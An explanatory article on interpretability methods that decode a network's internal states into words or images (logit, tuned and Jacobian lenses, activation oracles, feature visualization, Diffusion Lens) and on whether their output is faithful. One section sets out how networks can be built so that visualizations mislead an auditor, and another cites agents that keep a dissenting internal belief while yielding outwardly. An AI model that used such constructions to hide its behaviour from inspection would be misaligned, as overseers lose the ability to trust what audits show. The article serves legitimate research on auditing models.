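# Using a Model's Own Generator to Show Its Internal States, and Whether the Result Is Faithful

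## How a model's internal states are turned into pictures or text

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In one family of methods, researchers feed an internal state of the network, which is a list of numbers, to a generator that produces an image, a few words, or a paragraph. The generator is often the network itself or a copy of it. Researchers have used these methods to find out what a single artificial neuron responds to, what a half-finished image will show, and whether a language model's internal state represents that the model is being tested.

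An image model can draw a sharp picture, and a language model can write a fluent sentence, even when the internal state contained few of the details in the output. Anyone who relies on the output has to work out how much of it came from the state and how much the generator added.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers. The list at one layer and one token position is called an *activation*, or internal state. In the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 1,600 entries and the stack has 48 layers.

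In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer adds to the list and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this out as a sum. The activation after layer ℓ is the token's starting list plus everything that the layers up to ℓ have contributed:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ [ attention(k) + MLP(k) ], for k = 1 to ℓ

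Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately, often retrieving facts. Both add their outputs to a running total called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model multiplies this total by a fixed table of numbers, the output matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary (50,257 for GPT-2). It then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

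The entries of an activation in a middle layer have no labels. A single entry often responds to several unrelated things, and the leading hypothesis is that many concepts correspond to directions, which are combinations of many entries, and that there are more concepts than entries. A person can therefore learn almost nothing by reading the 1,600 numbers one at a time. Translating them requires a *decoder*, which is anything that turns an activation into an image or a text.

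### Where the decoder comes from

The decoder can be the model's own generator, unchanged, which requires no extra training. A researcher copies an activation from one run of the model, inserts it into another run, and lets the model continue. The output can degrade because the generator never received this kind of input in that place during training. A second option is to train a copy of the model to read activations. Activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, and natural language autoencoders, which describe one in a short text, both work this way. The decoder can also be a separate model, usually with an adapter that converts one network's activations into the other's format.

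In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) compared decoders on the same activations. They ran texts of at most 64 tokens through Llama-3.1-8B, kept the activation at the last token, and scored from 0 to 1 how well each decoder could answer questions about the text's gist and details. Two methods that use the unchanged model scored 0.03 and 0.12, while three kinds of trained copy scored much higher, between 0.42 and 0.49.

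It is less clear whether the decoder has to be a copy of the model under study. Barez and colleagues report that trained decoders usually work better when they start as copies, which they take as a hint that the model already encodes much of what is needed to interpret its own activations. With one older training recipe in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the copy scored 0.49 and a smaller separate model scored 0.44. With their own recipe, the same smaller model scored 0.62 and the copy 0.61. The copy's advantage therefore looks modest and depends on how the decoder is trained. These scores come only from questions about the source text, so they don't show whether a copy is better at reading content that the text does not contain, where privileged access to its own activations would matter.

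### Reading an activation as words

The simplest decoder uses one piece of the model's own machinery. In 2020 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT*, took GPT-2's output matrix, which normally acts only on the last layer's activation, and applied it to activations from the middle of the stack. This is the *logit lens* (logits are the raw scores before they become probabilities). With W for the output matrix and "norm" for the rescaling step that comes before it:

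scores = W · norm(h)

Sorting the scores gives the most likely words at that depth. For the fragment "We train GPT-3, an aut", a middle layer's top prediction was "oreceptor", and later layers produced the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early prediction was "million" and the final one was a comma, but the correct word was "billion". Very early layers often produced nonsense, and later predictions tended to be the right kind of word before they became exactly right.

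According to the post, the lens works because each layer adds to a running total, so the easiest thing for a layer to do is leave the total alone, and the same coordinates tend to survive from one layer to the next. This isn't guaranteed, since a network could rotate its numbers arbitrarily at every layer, undo the rotation later, and compute exactly the same thing. The lens would then show gibberish throughout.

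The logit lens works better in some models than in others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top word was often just the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens systematically gave some words too much probability and others too little, a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large model from one family differed by 0.0068 bits.

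Their *tuned lens* corrects for the drift with a trained matrix A and offset b for each layer:

scores = W · norm(A·h + b)

The lens is trained to predict the model's own final prediction rather than the correct next word, so training doesn't reward it for learning things that the model has not. The drawback is that the lens gets good at anticipating the output, even when a researcher wants to see the steps before it.

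In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a version that addresses this, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The *Jacobian lens* puts a measured matrix J where the tuned lens has a trained one:

scores = W · norm(J·h)

J records how a small nudge to an activation shifts the final-layer activations at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. If J leaves the activation unchanged, the formula is the same as the logit lens. The top words are those that such an activation, on average, makes the model more likely to produce now or later. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on evaluating 3² − 2 while it copied out an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one, though neither word was in the sentence. The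 tuned lens tended not to show such intermediate results. The Jacobian lens covers only words that are single tokens, and it returns noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

### When the readout and the answer disagree

A lens can show something different from the answer the model then gives. *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model that takes a picture and a question and replies in text. Asked whether there was a lamp in each of 39 photographs that contained none, the model answered yes every time. It also answered yes all 39 times when a lamp was present, so its answers did not depend on whether a lamp was there.

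The activations did carry some information about which objects were in the picture. The author applied the Jacobian lens to the roughly 576 positions that the picture occupies in the prompt, and noted where each object's name ranked among the 32,000 words of the vocabulary. Objects in the picture had a median rank of 16, compared with 111 for the absent lamp that the question named and 430 for absent objects it did not name. A plain logit lens gave the same separation, so the finding does not depend on the newer method. The author then asked the model to choose between two objects in the same photographs, with questions such as "a lamp or a dog?" and the options in both orders. The model got 77 of 78 right, counting "Dalmatian" as a dog.

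The post interprets this to mean that the network had the evidence all along, but a tendency to answer yes overrode it. The numbers are consistent with that, though they come from one model and 13 object categories. The gap between 430 and 111 also shows that just naming the lamp in the question made "lamp" easier to read at the image positions, so part of what a readout shows can come from the prompt.

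Internal states can also be turned into text. According to *Silent Dissent* (2026), language-model agents that yield to a majority still represent the premise they started from. The paper applies the logit and Jacobian lenses at the position where the agent's answer begins. The score is how often the relevant name reaches the top 100 words of the vocabulary, minus how often a control name does. The subtraction corrects for names that appear in a readout regardless of what the activation holds.

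### What the decoder supplies by itself

A lens only ranks words. A decoder that writes sentences or paints pictures has to fill in everything else as well, and what it fills in comes from its training. Call the activation h and the output x. A decoder whose training rewards plausible output approximates the probability of x given h, and Bayes' theorem splits that probability into two factors:

p(x | h) ∝ p(h | x) · p(x)

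The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The factor p(h | x) measures how well the activation fits a given output, and it is the only factor that uses evidence from the network. The factor p(x) is the *prior*, which describes what the decoder tends to produce without any information from the activation. *Deep adversarial neural decoding* (2017) uses this split to reconstruct what people were looking at from their brain responses, choosing the candidate with the highest product. If h carries no information, p(h | x) is the same for every x, and the output follows p(x).

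Suppose a decoder can draw only two animals, a common one with a prior of 0.9 and a rare one with a prior of 0.1. If an activation favors the rare animal 2 to 1, the products are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the rare animal and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the common one. The rare animal's probability is then 0.2 / 1.1, or 0.18, so a decoder that picks the most likely output still draws the common animal. It draws the rare one only when the evidence favors it by more than 9 to 1. At 20 to 1, for example, the rare animal's probability is 2.0 / 2.9, or 0.69.

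The drawing is equally sharp in all these cases, so its quality doesn't indicate how strong the evidence was. The errors also tend toward the ordinary, which is a problem for anyone inspecting a model for unusual content, because such content needs the most evidence before it shows. Repeated sampling helps a little. A decoder that samples at random from p(x | h), instead of always taking the likeliest output, would produce the rare animal about 18 times in 100 at odds of 2 to 1.

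The problem first arose in neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) warn in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that when a reconstruction method relies on a prior over natural images, a good-looking result no longer shows that the brain region encoded all the detail in it. Training can make the problem worse. In the extreme case, which *PixelGAN Autoencoders* (2017) describes, a decoder powerful enough to model the data by itself can score very well while ignoring the code it receives.

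The formula also suggests a check, the *no-signal control*, in which the decoder runs with the activation removed, shuffled or randomized. Whatever it still produces comes from its prior. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a closely related test. For a set of fine-tuned models, each with its own correct word, it counts how often descriptions of one model mention another model's word. These false hits were rare except for generic words. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for which some other word was correct, so a correct "book" is weak evidence that the decoder read the activation.

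Zhao and colleagues provide a similar baseline, using 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes. Three trained decoders got the patient's sex right in 99 to 100% of cases but invented the patient's name in 87 to 99%. A model that answered the same questions with no context still got the sex right 70% of the time, so about 30 points of the decoders' accuracy on sex come from reading the internal states. One version of the method that Zhao and colleagues propose also scored 70% on sex, which is no better than guessing.

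### What "faithful" can mean

People who call a decoder's output faithful may mean that its content was in the activation, that its claims about the input are true, or that the model goes on to use the content. The word best fits the first meaning. The other two should have their own names, because each property can hold or fail independently of the others and needs a different test.

The no-signal control addresses whether information is present in the activation, but a powerful decoder complicates that question. Interpretability researchers faced the same problem with probes, small classifiers trained to predict some property from an activation. Barez and colleagues describe a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, in which researchers train the probe again on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones. A probe that learns random labels just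 as well reveals little about the activation. A language model is a far more capable decoder than a probe, so it may recover the gist of the input text from the activation and use that to infer an answer the activation didn't contain.

We can check whether a description is true by comparing it with the input text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses *confabulation* for claims that fail this comparison, such as naming a king when the passage mentions only his dynasty. In a stricter sense, confabulation is fluent, specific content that neither the activation nor the text supports. Comparing the description with the text can't establish this on its own. If a model misreads its input, a decoder that reports the misreading is faithful to the activation but wrong about the text. A decoder can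 also guess a patient's sex correctly without reading it from the activation.

Whether the model uses the decoded content is the hardest thing to establish. An activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads, and a decoder will report it along with the rest. The test is to change the content and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. In one test of the Jacobian lens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to think of a sport, and the readout included "Soccer". Replacing the soccer direction in the activations with the rugby direction made the model name rugby. Across fourteen categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's top five candidates in 88% of trials. Belrose and colleagues instead erased the directions that most affected the tuned lens from the activations, and found that these directions tended to have an unusually large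 effect on the model's own output too.

A change in behavior after such an edit is good evidence that the model uses the edited information, provided the edit disturbed nothing else. No change is much weaker evidence of disuse because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same output by another route. A model can also use information in one task but not in another. LLaVA's replies to the yes-or-no question about the lamp did not depend on what was in the photographs. Yet replacing "dog" with "cat" in the activations behind a picture of a Dalmatian led the model to describe a cat with black and white spots.

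## Images synthesized to excite a chosen neuron

In 2009, Erhan and colleagues proposed finding out what a single neuron in an image-recognition network responds to by computing an image that makes the neuron's activation as high as possible. Researchers call this method *activation maximization* and the resulting images *feature visualizations*. The method starts from a neuron and searches for an input, whereas a logit lens starts from an activation that some input produced. A feature visualization is faithful if it shows what makes the neuron respond when the network processes ordinary pictures.

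An easier way to study a neuron is to run many photographs through the network and keep those with the highest activations. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) explain in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* that these photographs may not show which features matter to the neuron. If a neuron responds to photographs of lawn mowers on grass, for example, it is unclear whether the grass matters. If an image synthesized from scratch for the same neuron also contains grass, the grass probably matters. This inference fails if the method tends to draw grass under lawn mowers regardless of the neuron, so the value of the approach depends on how much of the image comes from the neuron rather than the method.

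### Following the gradient

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) sets out the basic procedure. Let f(x) be the activation of the chosen neuron when the network processes the image x. The search starts from random noise. At each step the computer works out the gradient ∂f/∂x, which gives, for every pixel, how much a small change in its color would raise the activation. It then changes all the pixels a little in that direction:

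x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

The number η sets the step size. The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. The search usually ends at a local maximum, an image that no small change improves, so different starting noise can lead to different images.

Without further constraints, the image looks like static to a person, even though the neuron responds to it very strongly. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and nothing in the procedure favors them. The gradient also tends to build up fine, high-frequency patterns. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, connect this tendency to the sensitivity that makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with barely noticeable changes that alter the output. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are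 Made of This*, point to a second cause: each convolutional block, a common component of image networks, adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient, so the problem gets worse in deeper layers.

The noisy image is faithful in the narrow sense that it excites the neuron, but it doesn't help anyone understand how the neuron responds to photographs.

### Adding a prior

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty R(x) that is large for unnatural images:

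x* = argmax [ f(x) − λ·R(x) ]

Here "argmax" means the image that makes the expression in brackets largest, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One popular penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, so it favors smooth images. Other researchers blur the image between steps, or shift and rotate it at random so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after small movements build up. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined random transformations with a search over the image's frequencies instead of its pixels. Most of the later tests use their version.

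These penalties, or *regularizers*, act as priors. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that maximizing f(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(f(x)) · exp(−λR(x)). The second factor corresponds to p(x), the prior in Bayes' theorem. An image may therefore be smooth because the neuron responds to smooth things or because the penalty smoothed it.

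Nguyen and colleagues replaced the hand-made penalty with a second network, a generator G that turns a list of numbers y, called a code, into a realistic image. They searched over codes:

y* = argmax [ f(G(y)) − λ·‖y‖ ]

The gradient now runs from the neuron back through the image to the code. Both networks stay fixed, and the search can reach only images that G can produce. The remaining penalty, on the code's length ‖y‖, is small (λ = 0.005). The researchers also kept each entry of the code within a range typical of real photographs, which improved the images substantially.

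Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained the generator to reconstruct a photograph from the list of features that the first part of a classifier, CaffeNet, computes from it. CaffeNet has eight layers and learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The generator's training rewarded images that were close to the original photograph, that produced similar features in CaffeNet, and that were classified as real by another network, which was still learning to distinguish generated images from real ones. The third reward pushes the generator to add convincing detail even where the features don't determine it.

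The images were the most realistic that activation maximization had produced up to then. The researchers chose the search settings that gave the best images. They found no correlation between how strongly a neuron responded and how recognizable its image was, so a clear image is not evidence of a strong response.

They also tested whether the images reflect the neuron or the generator. They trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered ones. To make the altered classes, they cut the photographs into quarters and reassembled them in random order for one network, swapped the color channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. The same generator, trained only on normal photographs, produced cut-up objects, wrong colors and washed-out details for the neurons that had learned the altered classes, and mostly normal images for the others.

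This is good evidence that the prior does not determine everything. But the alterations affected every photograph in a class, and the researchers knew beforehand what to look for. The test doesn't show whether a particular detail, such as the grass under the lawn mower, comes from the neuron. The generator also drew faces badly, and its images got worse when the network under study had a different design from CaffeNet.

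### The cost of readable images

Zhou and colleagues give a formula that makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose we want a set of images with a high average activation that otherwise stays as close as possible to the distribution p(x) of natural images. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β·f(x))

where β sets how much the activation counts. At β = 0 the neuron has no influence and the images are random samples from the prior. Suppose that a photograph is 1,000 times more probable under the prior than some strange texture, and that the texture's activation is higher by 3. At β = 1 the texture gains a factor of exp(3), about 20, so the photograph is still favored by about 50 to 1. At β = 3 the factor is exp(9), about 8,100, and the texture is favored by about 8 to 1. The neuron is the same in both cases, but a person would probably describe it differently.

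Fel and colleagues observed this trade-off between naturalness and neuron activation when they tested their method, MACO, on an image classifier called FlexiViT. MACO crops the image at random and adds noise during the search, which favors more natural results. The target neuron's output averaged 5.05 with both steps, 8.18 without the cropping, and 11.7 without either. Across the same sequence, the FID, a measure of distance from natural images, rose from 208 to 325.

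Fel and colleagues argue that with a learned prior, nobody can separate the generator's contribution from that of the network under study. The problem is larger with today's generators, which encode far more information about the world than the one from 2016. *DEXTER* (2025), for example, searches for a text prompt that leads the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce an image that excites the chosen neuron. Stable Diffusion fills in whatever the prompt leaves open. Zhou and colleagues add that a prompt can convey only what words can describe, so if a neuron responds to a texture that has no name, the resulting image may show the nearest thing that does.

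### Networks built to fool the method

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a feature visualization can be completely wrong about a neuron. They call a method unreliable if someone can change a neuron's visualization without changing how the neuron behaves on the relevant test images, and they built networks in which this happens.

Their first construction is a circuit of six neurons. Neuron F responds to feathers and neuron D to donuts. Neuron E is a small classifier that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one. This is an easy distinction, because activation maximization starts from noise and its images never look quite like photographs. Three more neurons combine the signals, which one can write as follows, with k a large constant and ReLU an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero:

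B = ReLU(D − k·E)

C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F, the feather signal. During activation maximization, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Visualizing A therefore produces a donut, even though in real photographs A responds only to feathers.

The researchers added such a circuit to every neuron in the last layer of Inception-V1, a widely studied image classifier, and shifted all the visualizations by 100 places, so that each class's neuron produced the picture for a different class. With a small change, they could make a neuron's visualization show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%, because the classifier E was right 99.49% of the time.

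A second construction needs no classifier, because synthetic images usually drive activations far above any that photographs produce. In one layer of another network, ResNet-50, the researchers added a component to each channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image) and set its threshold so high that no natural image switched it on. Activation maximization did switch it on, and the component then dominated the search. All 512 channels in the layer produced nearly the same picture, while the network's accuracy did not change.

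Both constructions require someone, such as a company that wants to hide something from an auditor, to alter the network. Geirhos and colleagues concede that this may rarely be realistic. Both also exploit a difference between synthetic images and photographs, so a method that produced convincing photographs at ordinary activation levels would avoid these particular tricks. The experiments matter mostly because they prove that a network can process synthetic and natural images so differently that the visualization is irrelevant.

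The researchers then looked for the same difference in an unmodified Inception-V1. They took visualizations of the last-layer neurons, where the correct class is known, and passed them through the network. At each layer, they correlated the activations with those from photographs of the same class. They scaled the result so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

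The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. In the low-scoring layers, a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since these respond to edges and textures, but the low scores extended into layers that researchers usually associate with parts of objects. The network classifies the synthetic image as a cat largely through different processing, so the image is a poor guide to how the network recognizes real cats. This test covers one network and the 2017 method, but it takes little compute to run on others, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for any new visualization method.

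### What the maximum of a function reveals

The same paper also proves that no method based only on the inputs that activate a neuron most and least can guarantee correct predictions. In the proof, a neuron is a function f that assigns each image a value between 0 and 1. The user receives the images with the highest and lowest values, along with those values, and can use any rule to predict f for new images.

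If the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1, a user who always guesses 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. By the first theorem, no other rule guarantees a smaller error. For any rule and any function, there is another function of the same kind, with the same minimum and maximum, for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range at some image. This holds even if the user knows that f is a neural network, that it was trained to fit data, or that it only rises as pixels get brighter. A second theorem extends the result to the easier task of predicting whether a new image's value is nearer to the maximum or the minimum.

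Two neurons can have the same most and least exciting images but respond differently to other images. Suppose one neuron computes 0.9a + 0.1b from pixels a and b, and another computes 0.1a + 0.9b. Both give 1 when both pixels are white and 0 when both are black, but when a is white and b is black, the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. Users can reliably predict a neuron's other responses from its extremes only if its function is very simple, such as a straight line with a single input, or, for the easier task, if they know that the function changes slowly.

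The theorems concern worst-case guarantees. They assume the user sees only the two extreme images, whereas researchers often synthesize several different images for a neuron. The theorems also cover functions that training on photographs might never produce. Visualizations could therefore still be useful for neurons in real networks, but experiments are needed to determine whether they are.

### Whether people can predict the neuron

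Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on people. Participants saw reference images that excited a channel of Inception-V1 very strongly and others that excited it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would also excite it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The references were synthetic images made with the 2017 method in one condition and photographs from ImageNet in another.

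In the first experiment, with 10 participants, people were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the same setup gave 72% and 91%. When participants saw only one strongly exciting image, the figures were about 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than other people, and synthetic images did not do significantly better on channels that Olah and colleagues had picked as especially easy to interpret.

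Synthetic images carry information about the neuron, but less than the photographs the researchers included as a simple baseline. Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs, but Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of an explanation is to predict what the network does with natural inputs. A better objection is that the task didn't require people to separate the lawn mower from the grass. The two test photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range, so people could choose correctly from an overall resemblance to the references.

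In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that requires knowing which part of an image excites a channel. They took a photograph that strongly excites the channel and made two copies, each with a different part covered by a square in the average color of the pixels beneath it. One square covered the part that affected the channel's activation most, and the other covered the part that affected it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the channel more. The study recruited 323 people online, and each saw only one kind of reference image.

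Participants were right 67% of the time with synthetic references, and 66% to 67% of the time with photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the important patch. With no references, they were still right 60% of the time, perhaps because hiding the main object in a photograph usually affects the neuron's activation. The photographs no longer had an advantage, but neither did the synthetic images, even though this task should have shown their supposed advantage most clearly. Both studies tested the 2017 method on one network, so other kinds of synthetic images might do better.

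*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared vision models in similar experiments and found that neither larger models nor more training data made individual neurons easier for people to interpret.

### Borrowing the statistics of real photographs

MACO tries to get readable images from a much weaker prior than a generator. Any image is a sum of waves, and each wave has a *magnitude*, which is its strength, and a *phase*, which is its position. People recognize objects mainly from the phases. Fel and colleagues fix the magnitudes r at their average over a large set of photographs and search only over the phases φ:

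x = F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ))

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves together to form an image. High-frequency noise can no longer dominate the image because the total amount of fine detail is set in advance.

The researchers tested MACO with 174 people, using the task with partly hidden photographs on neurons from the output layers of three networks. People who saw MACO's images predicted the neurons significantly better than people who saw images from the 2017 method. Those who saw the 2017 images did not do significantly better than people who saw no synthesized images. None of the four conditions replaced the synthesized images with photographs, so the study does not show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

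MACO reduces what the prior can contribute, because its table of magnitudes is the same for every neuron and can't supply a shark or a patch of grass. But the table also fixes how much fine detail the image has. For a neuron trained on blurry photographs, like those in the test by Nguyen and colleagues, MACO would have to produce an image with the usual amount of detail. Fel and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that a visualization may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images to show an unusual feature that a network relies on.

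*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the synthetic image to real ones instead of maximizing the activation. It collects about 50 reference images, either photographs of a class or, for a hidden neuron, the image patches that excite it most. It then adjusts the synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the references. For hidden neurons, it also weights the activations by how much each contributes to the target, which should make a background that merely accompanies the target fade.

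VITAL's images are much easier to recognize than MACO's. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with captions, named the correct class for 67% of VITAL's images for ResNet-50, compared with 13% for MACO and 69% for real photographs. In a 42-person study using Zimmermann and colleagues' task, participants were right about hidden neurons 95% of the time with VITAL and 89% with MACO. VITAL's images also excited hidden neurons about as much as the 50 most effective photographs, while MACO's excited them less.

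Those last two results suggest that the images do show something about the neuron. CLIP's score is weaker evidence, since a method that drew a typical member of the class without using the network would also score well. Much of VITAL's output comes from the reference images. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from outside the class to the references, CLIP's score fell from 67% to 47%, but the network under study still assigned 99.9% of the resulting images to the right class. VITAL relies on a prior as much as a generator does, but its prior is a set of photographs that a researcher can look at. VITAL's images are best seen as a summary of those photographs, and it is unclear how much they add to simply looking at the photographs.

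Zhou and colleagues keep a powerful generator but try to control its influence. Their method, EnergyDPS, draws samples from the distribution q(x) given earlier. It uses a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in many steps, and steers each step toward higher activation. They targeted features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features tend to be easier to interpret than single neurons.

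The researchers tuned three methods to reach similar activations for 100 features of the vision model DINOv3. Human raters, who did not know which method had made the images, scored each set of four images from 1 to 4 for how clearly it expressed a shared concept. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, MACO 1.92, and DiffExplainer, which searches over text prompts, 1.95.

MACO's images excited the features at least as strongly, so activation can't explain the gap in ratings. Many different images excite a feature equally, and the diffusion prior favors the ones that people find readable. Zhou and colleagues accept that such a prior may miss unnatural patterns that the model uses, but their method makes it easy to run a no-signal control by setting β to zero.

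### Searching inside an image generator

Szokalski and Modrzejewski adapted activation maximization to image generators. They studied a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a latent diffusion model, which removes noise from a compressed form of the image (the latent), then expands it into pixels with a decoder. Their method, latent visualization by optimization, searches for a latent that excites a chosen feature inside the model. The network under study and the decoder are therefore parts of the same system.

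A feature can behave differently early and late in denoising, so the researchers first find the steps at which it is most often active and treat each separately. They can also mix the latent with the amount of noise the model normally receives at that step. Two penalties keep the latent's values within the decoder's usual range, because values outside it produce overexposed images.

The search also starts from a *steered* image instead of noise. The researchers make this image by adding the chosen feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates a picture. Without this starting image, the search ended in high-frequency noise for every channel and feature they tried during calibration, even though it ran in the generator's latent space.

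Content in the final image may therefore come from the starting picture. The paper gives an example from the steering stage, where a house-like shape appeared when the researchers steered one channel. The same shape appeared for unrelated channels when they reused the random seed, so it came from the seed rather than the channel. In another case, a feature produced human figures at two steps, but at a third step, where its activation was lowest, it produced plain images resembling the steered starting picture.

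The best evidence that the method can add something is a feature that seems to respond to diagonal compositions. Its visualizations showed strokes from the top left to the bottom right across different seeds and steps. The photographs and paintings that excited it shared this arrangement but had no common object, so a person could easily miss the pattern. The steered images did not show a consistent diagonal, which suggests that the search found the pattern. The visualizations reached activations of 7 to 10.6, but the feature's maximum in normal use is 3 to 4, so they show it under unusual conditions.

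The researchers judged the results by eye and chose the settings that made them look best. When they strengthened a regularizer, the image for one feature changed from a muddy texture to clear cables. Cables also appear in the images that excite that feature, so the clearer picture may well be more faithful, but choosing settings by appearance could also select images that only look convincing. A stricter test would start the search for the diagonal feature from an image steered toward another feature and check whether the diagonal still appears.

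## Images generated from the unfinished states of an image model

Activation maximization searches for an image that strongly activates a neuron. With a text-to-image system, researchers can skip this search because one part of the system already turns activations into images. They can give that part an activation from an earlier stage of the computation and look at the image it produces.

### From a prompt to a picture

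A typical text-to-image system has three parts. The text encoder is a language model that runs the prompt through its layers and produces one activation per token. The diffusion model starts from a latent of pure noise and removes some of the noise at each of perhaps 28 steps. At every step it uses the encoder's activations through cross-attention, which moves information from the prompt's tokens to positions in the picture. An image decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels.

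A prompt like "a dog" leaves most of the picture open, including the breed, background and camera angle. These depend on the starting noise and on what the diffusion model learned in training. Researchers set the noise with a number called a seed. With the same prompt, they can reuse the seed to repeat a picture exactly or change it to get a different one.

Let h(L) stand for the activations at the encoder's last layer, "norm" for the final rescaling step, and Diff for everything after the encoder. The system then computes

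image = Diff(norm(h(L)))

### Drawing the layers of the text encoder

Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, replaced the last layer with an earlier layer ℓ:

image = Diff(norm(h(ℓ)))

This is the logit lens with the unchanged diffusion model in place of the output matrix.

The researchers studied Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose text encoder is a version of CLIP, and Deep Floyd, whose encoder is the language model T5-XXL. They generated images from every fourth layer of each encoder, up to layer 24, with four seeds per prompt. Ten human annotators and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, answered questions about the pictures, such as whether an object was present and had the right color. GPT-4V gave 37% of the roughly 66,560 answers. The main results cover only prompts for which every picture from the last layer was correct, so the diffusion model could draw their content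 from the encoder's usual output.

In Deep Floyd, single objects appeared between layers 4 and 16, colored objects between layers 16 and 20, and pairs of colored objects between layers 20 and 24. The picture for "a cow" was complete by layer 8, but the one for "a pink snail and an orange donut" was not correct until layer 24. Earlier pictures often showed the right things in the wrong arrangement. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, and layer 20 gave a cake with clouds for frosting. Toker and colleagues describe the early layers as a "bag of concepts", which contains the concepts but not the relations between them.

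Familiar animals, such as the kangaroo, appeared as early as layer 8, but unfamiliar ones, such as the dik-dik (a small antelope), appeared mostly in the top layers. In Deep Floyd, the pictures tended to progress from some kind of animal to a mammal to the right species, while in Stable Diffusion the first meaningful picture already resembled the final animal. The faces of 30 celebrities became recognizable only in the last layers.

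The two systems also differed in which of two nouns appeared first in the pictures. In Stable Diffusion it was usually the noun that came earlier in the sentence, and in Deep Floyd it was more often the noun that the other depended on grammatically. Toker and colleagues suggest that the encoders' training may explain this, but the systems also have different diffusion models, which could contribute to any difference between their pictures.

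### What a wrong picture from an early layer means

Toker and colleagues interpret these results as showing that the encoder needs more layers to represent complex prompts and retrieves knowledge about rare animals gradually. But the diffusion model was trained only on final-layer activations. If it generates the wrong animal from layer 8, the activations there may not yet contain information about what a dik-dik looks like, or they may contain it in a format the diffusion model cannot use.

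The encoder's first layer receives the prompt's tokens, which already specify the animal. The late appearance of the dik-dik therefore shows only when that information becomes usable by this diffusion model.

When Toker and colleagues left out the final rescaling step, the pictures were meaningless, although this step adds no information about the prompt. A state in the wrong format can therefore produce a meaningless picture even if it contains information about the prompt. The tuned lens trains a translation for each layer, but they chose not to, because the translation might add content of its own. Using an untrained lens makes it easier to trust what appears in a picture but harder to interpret what is missing.

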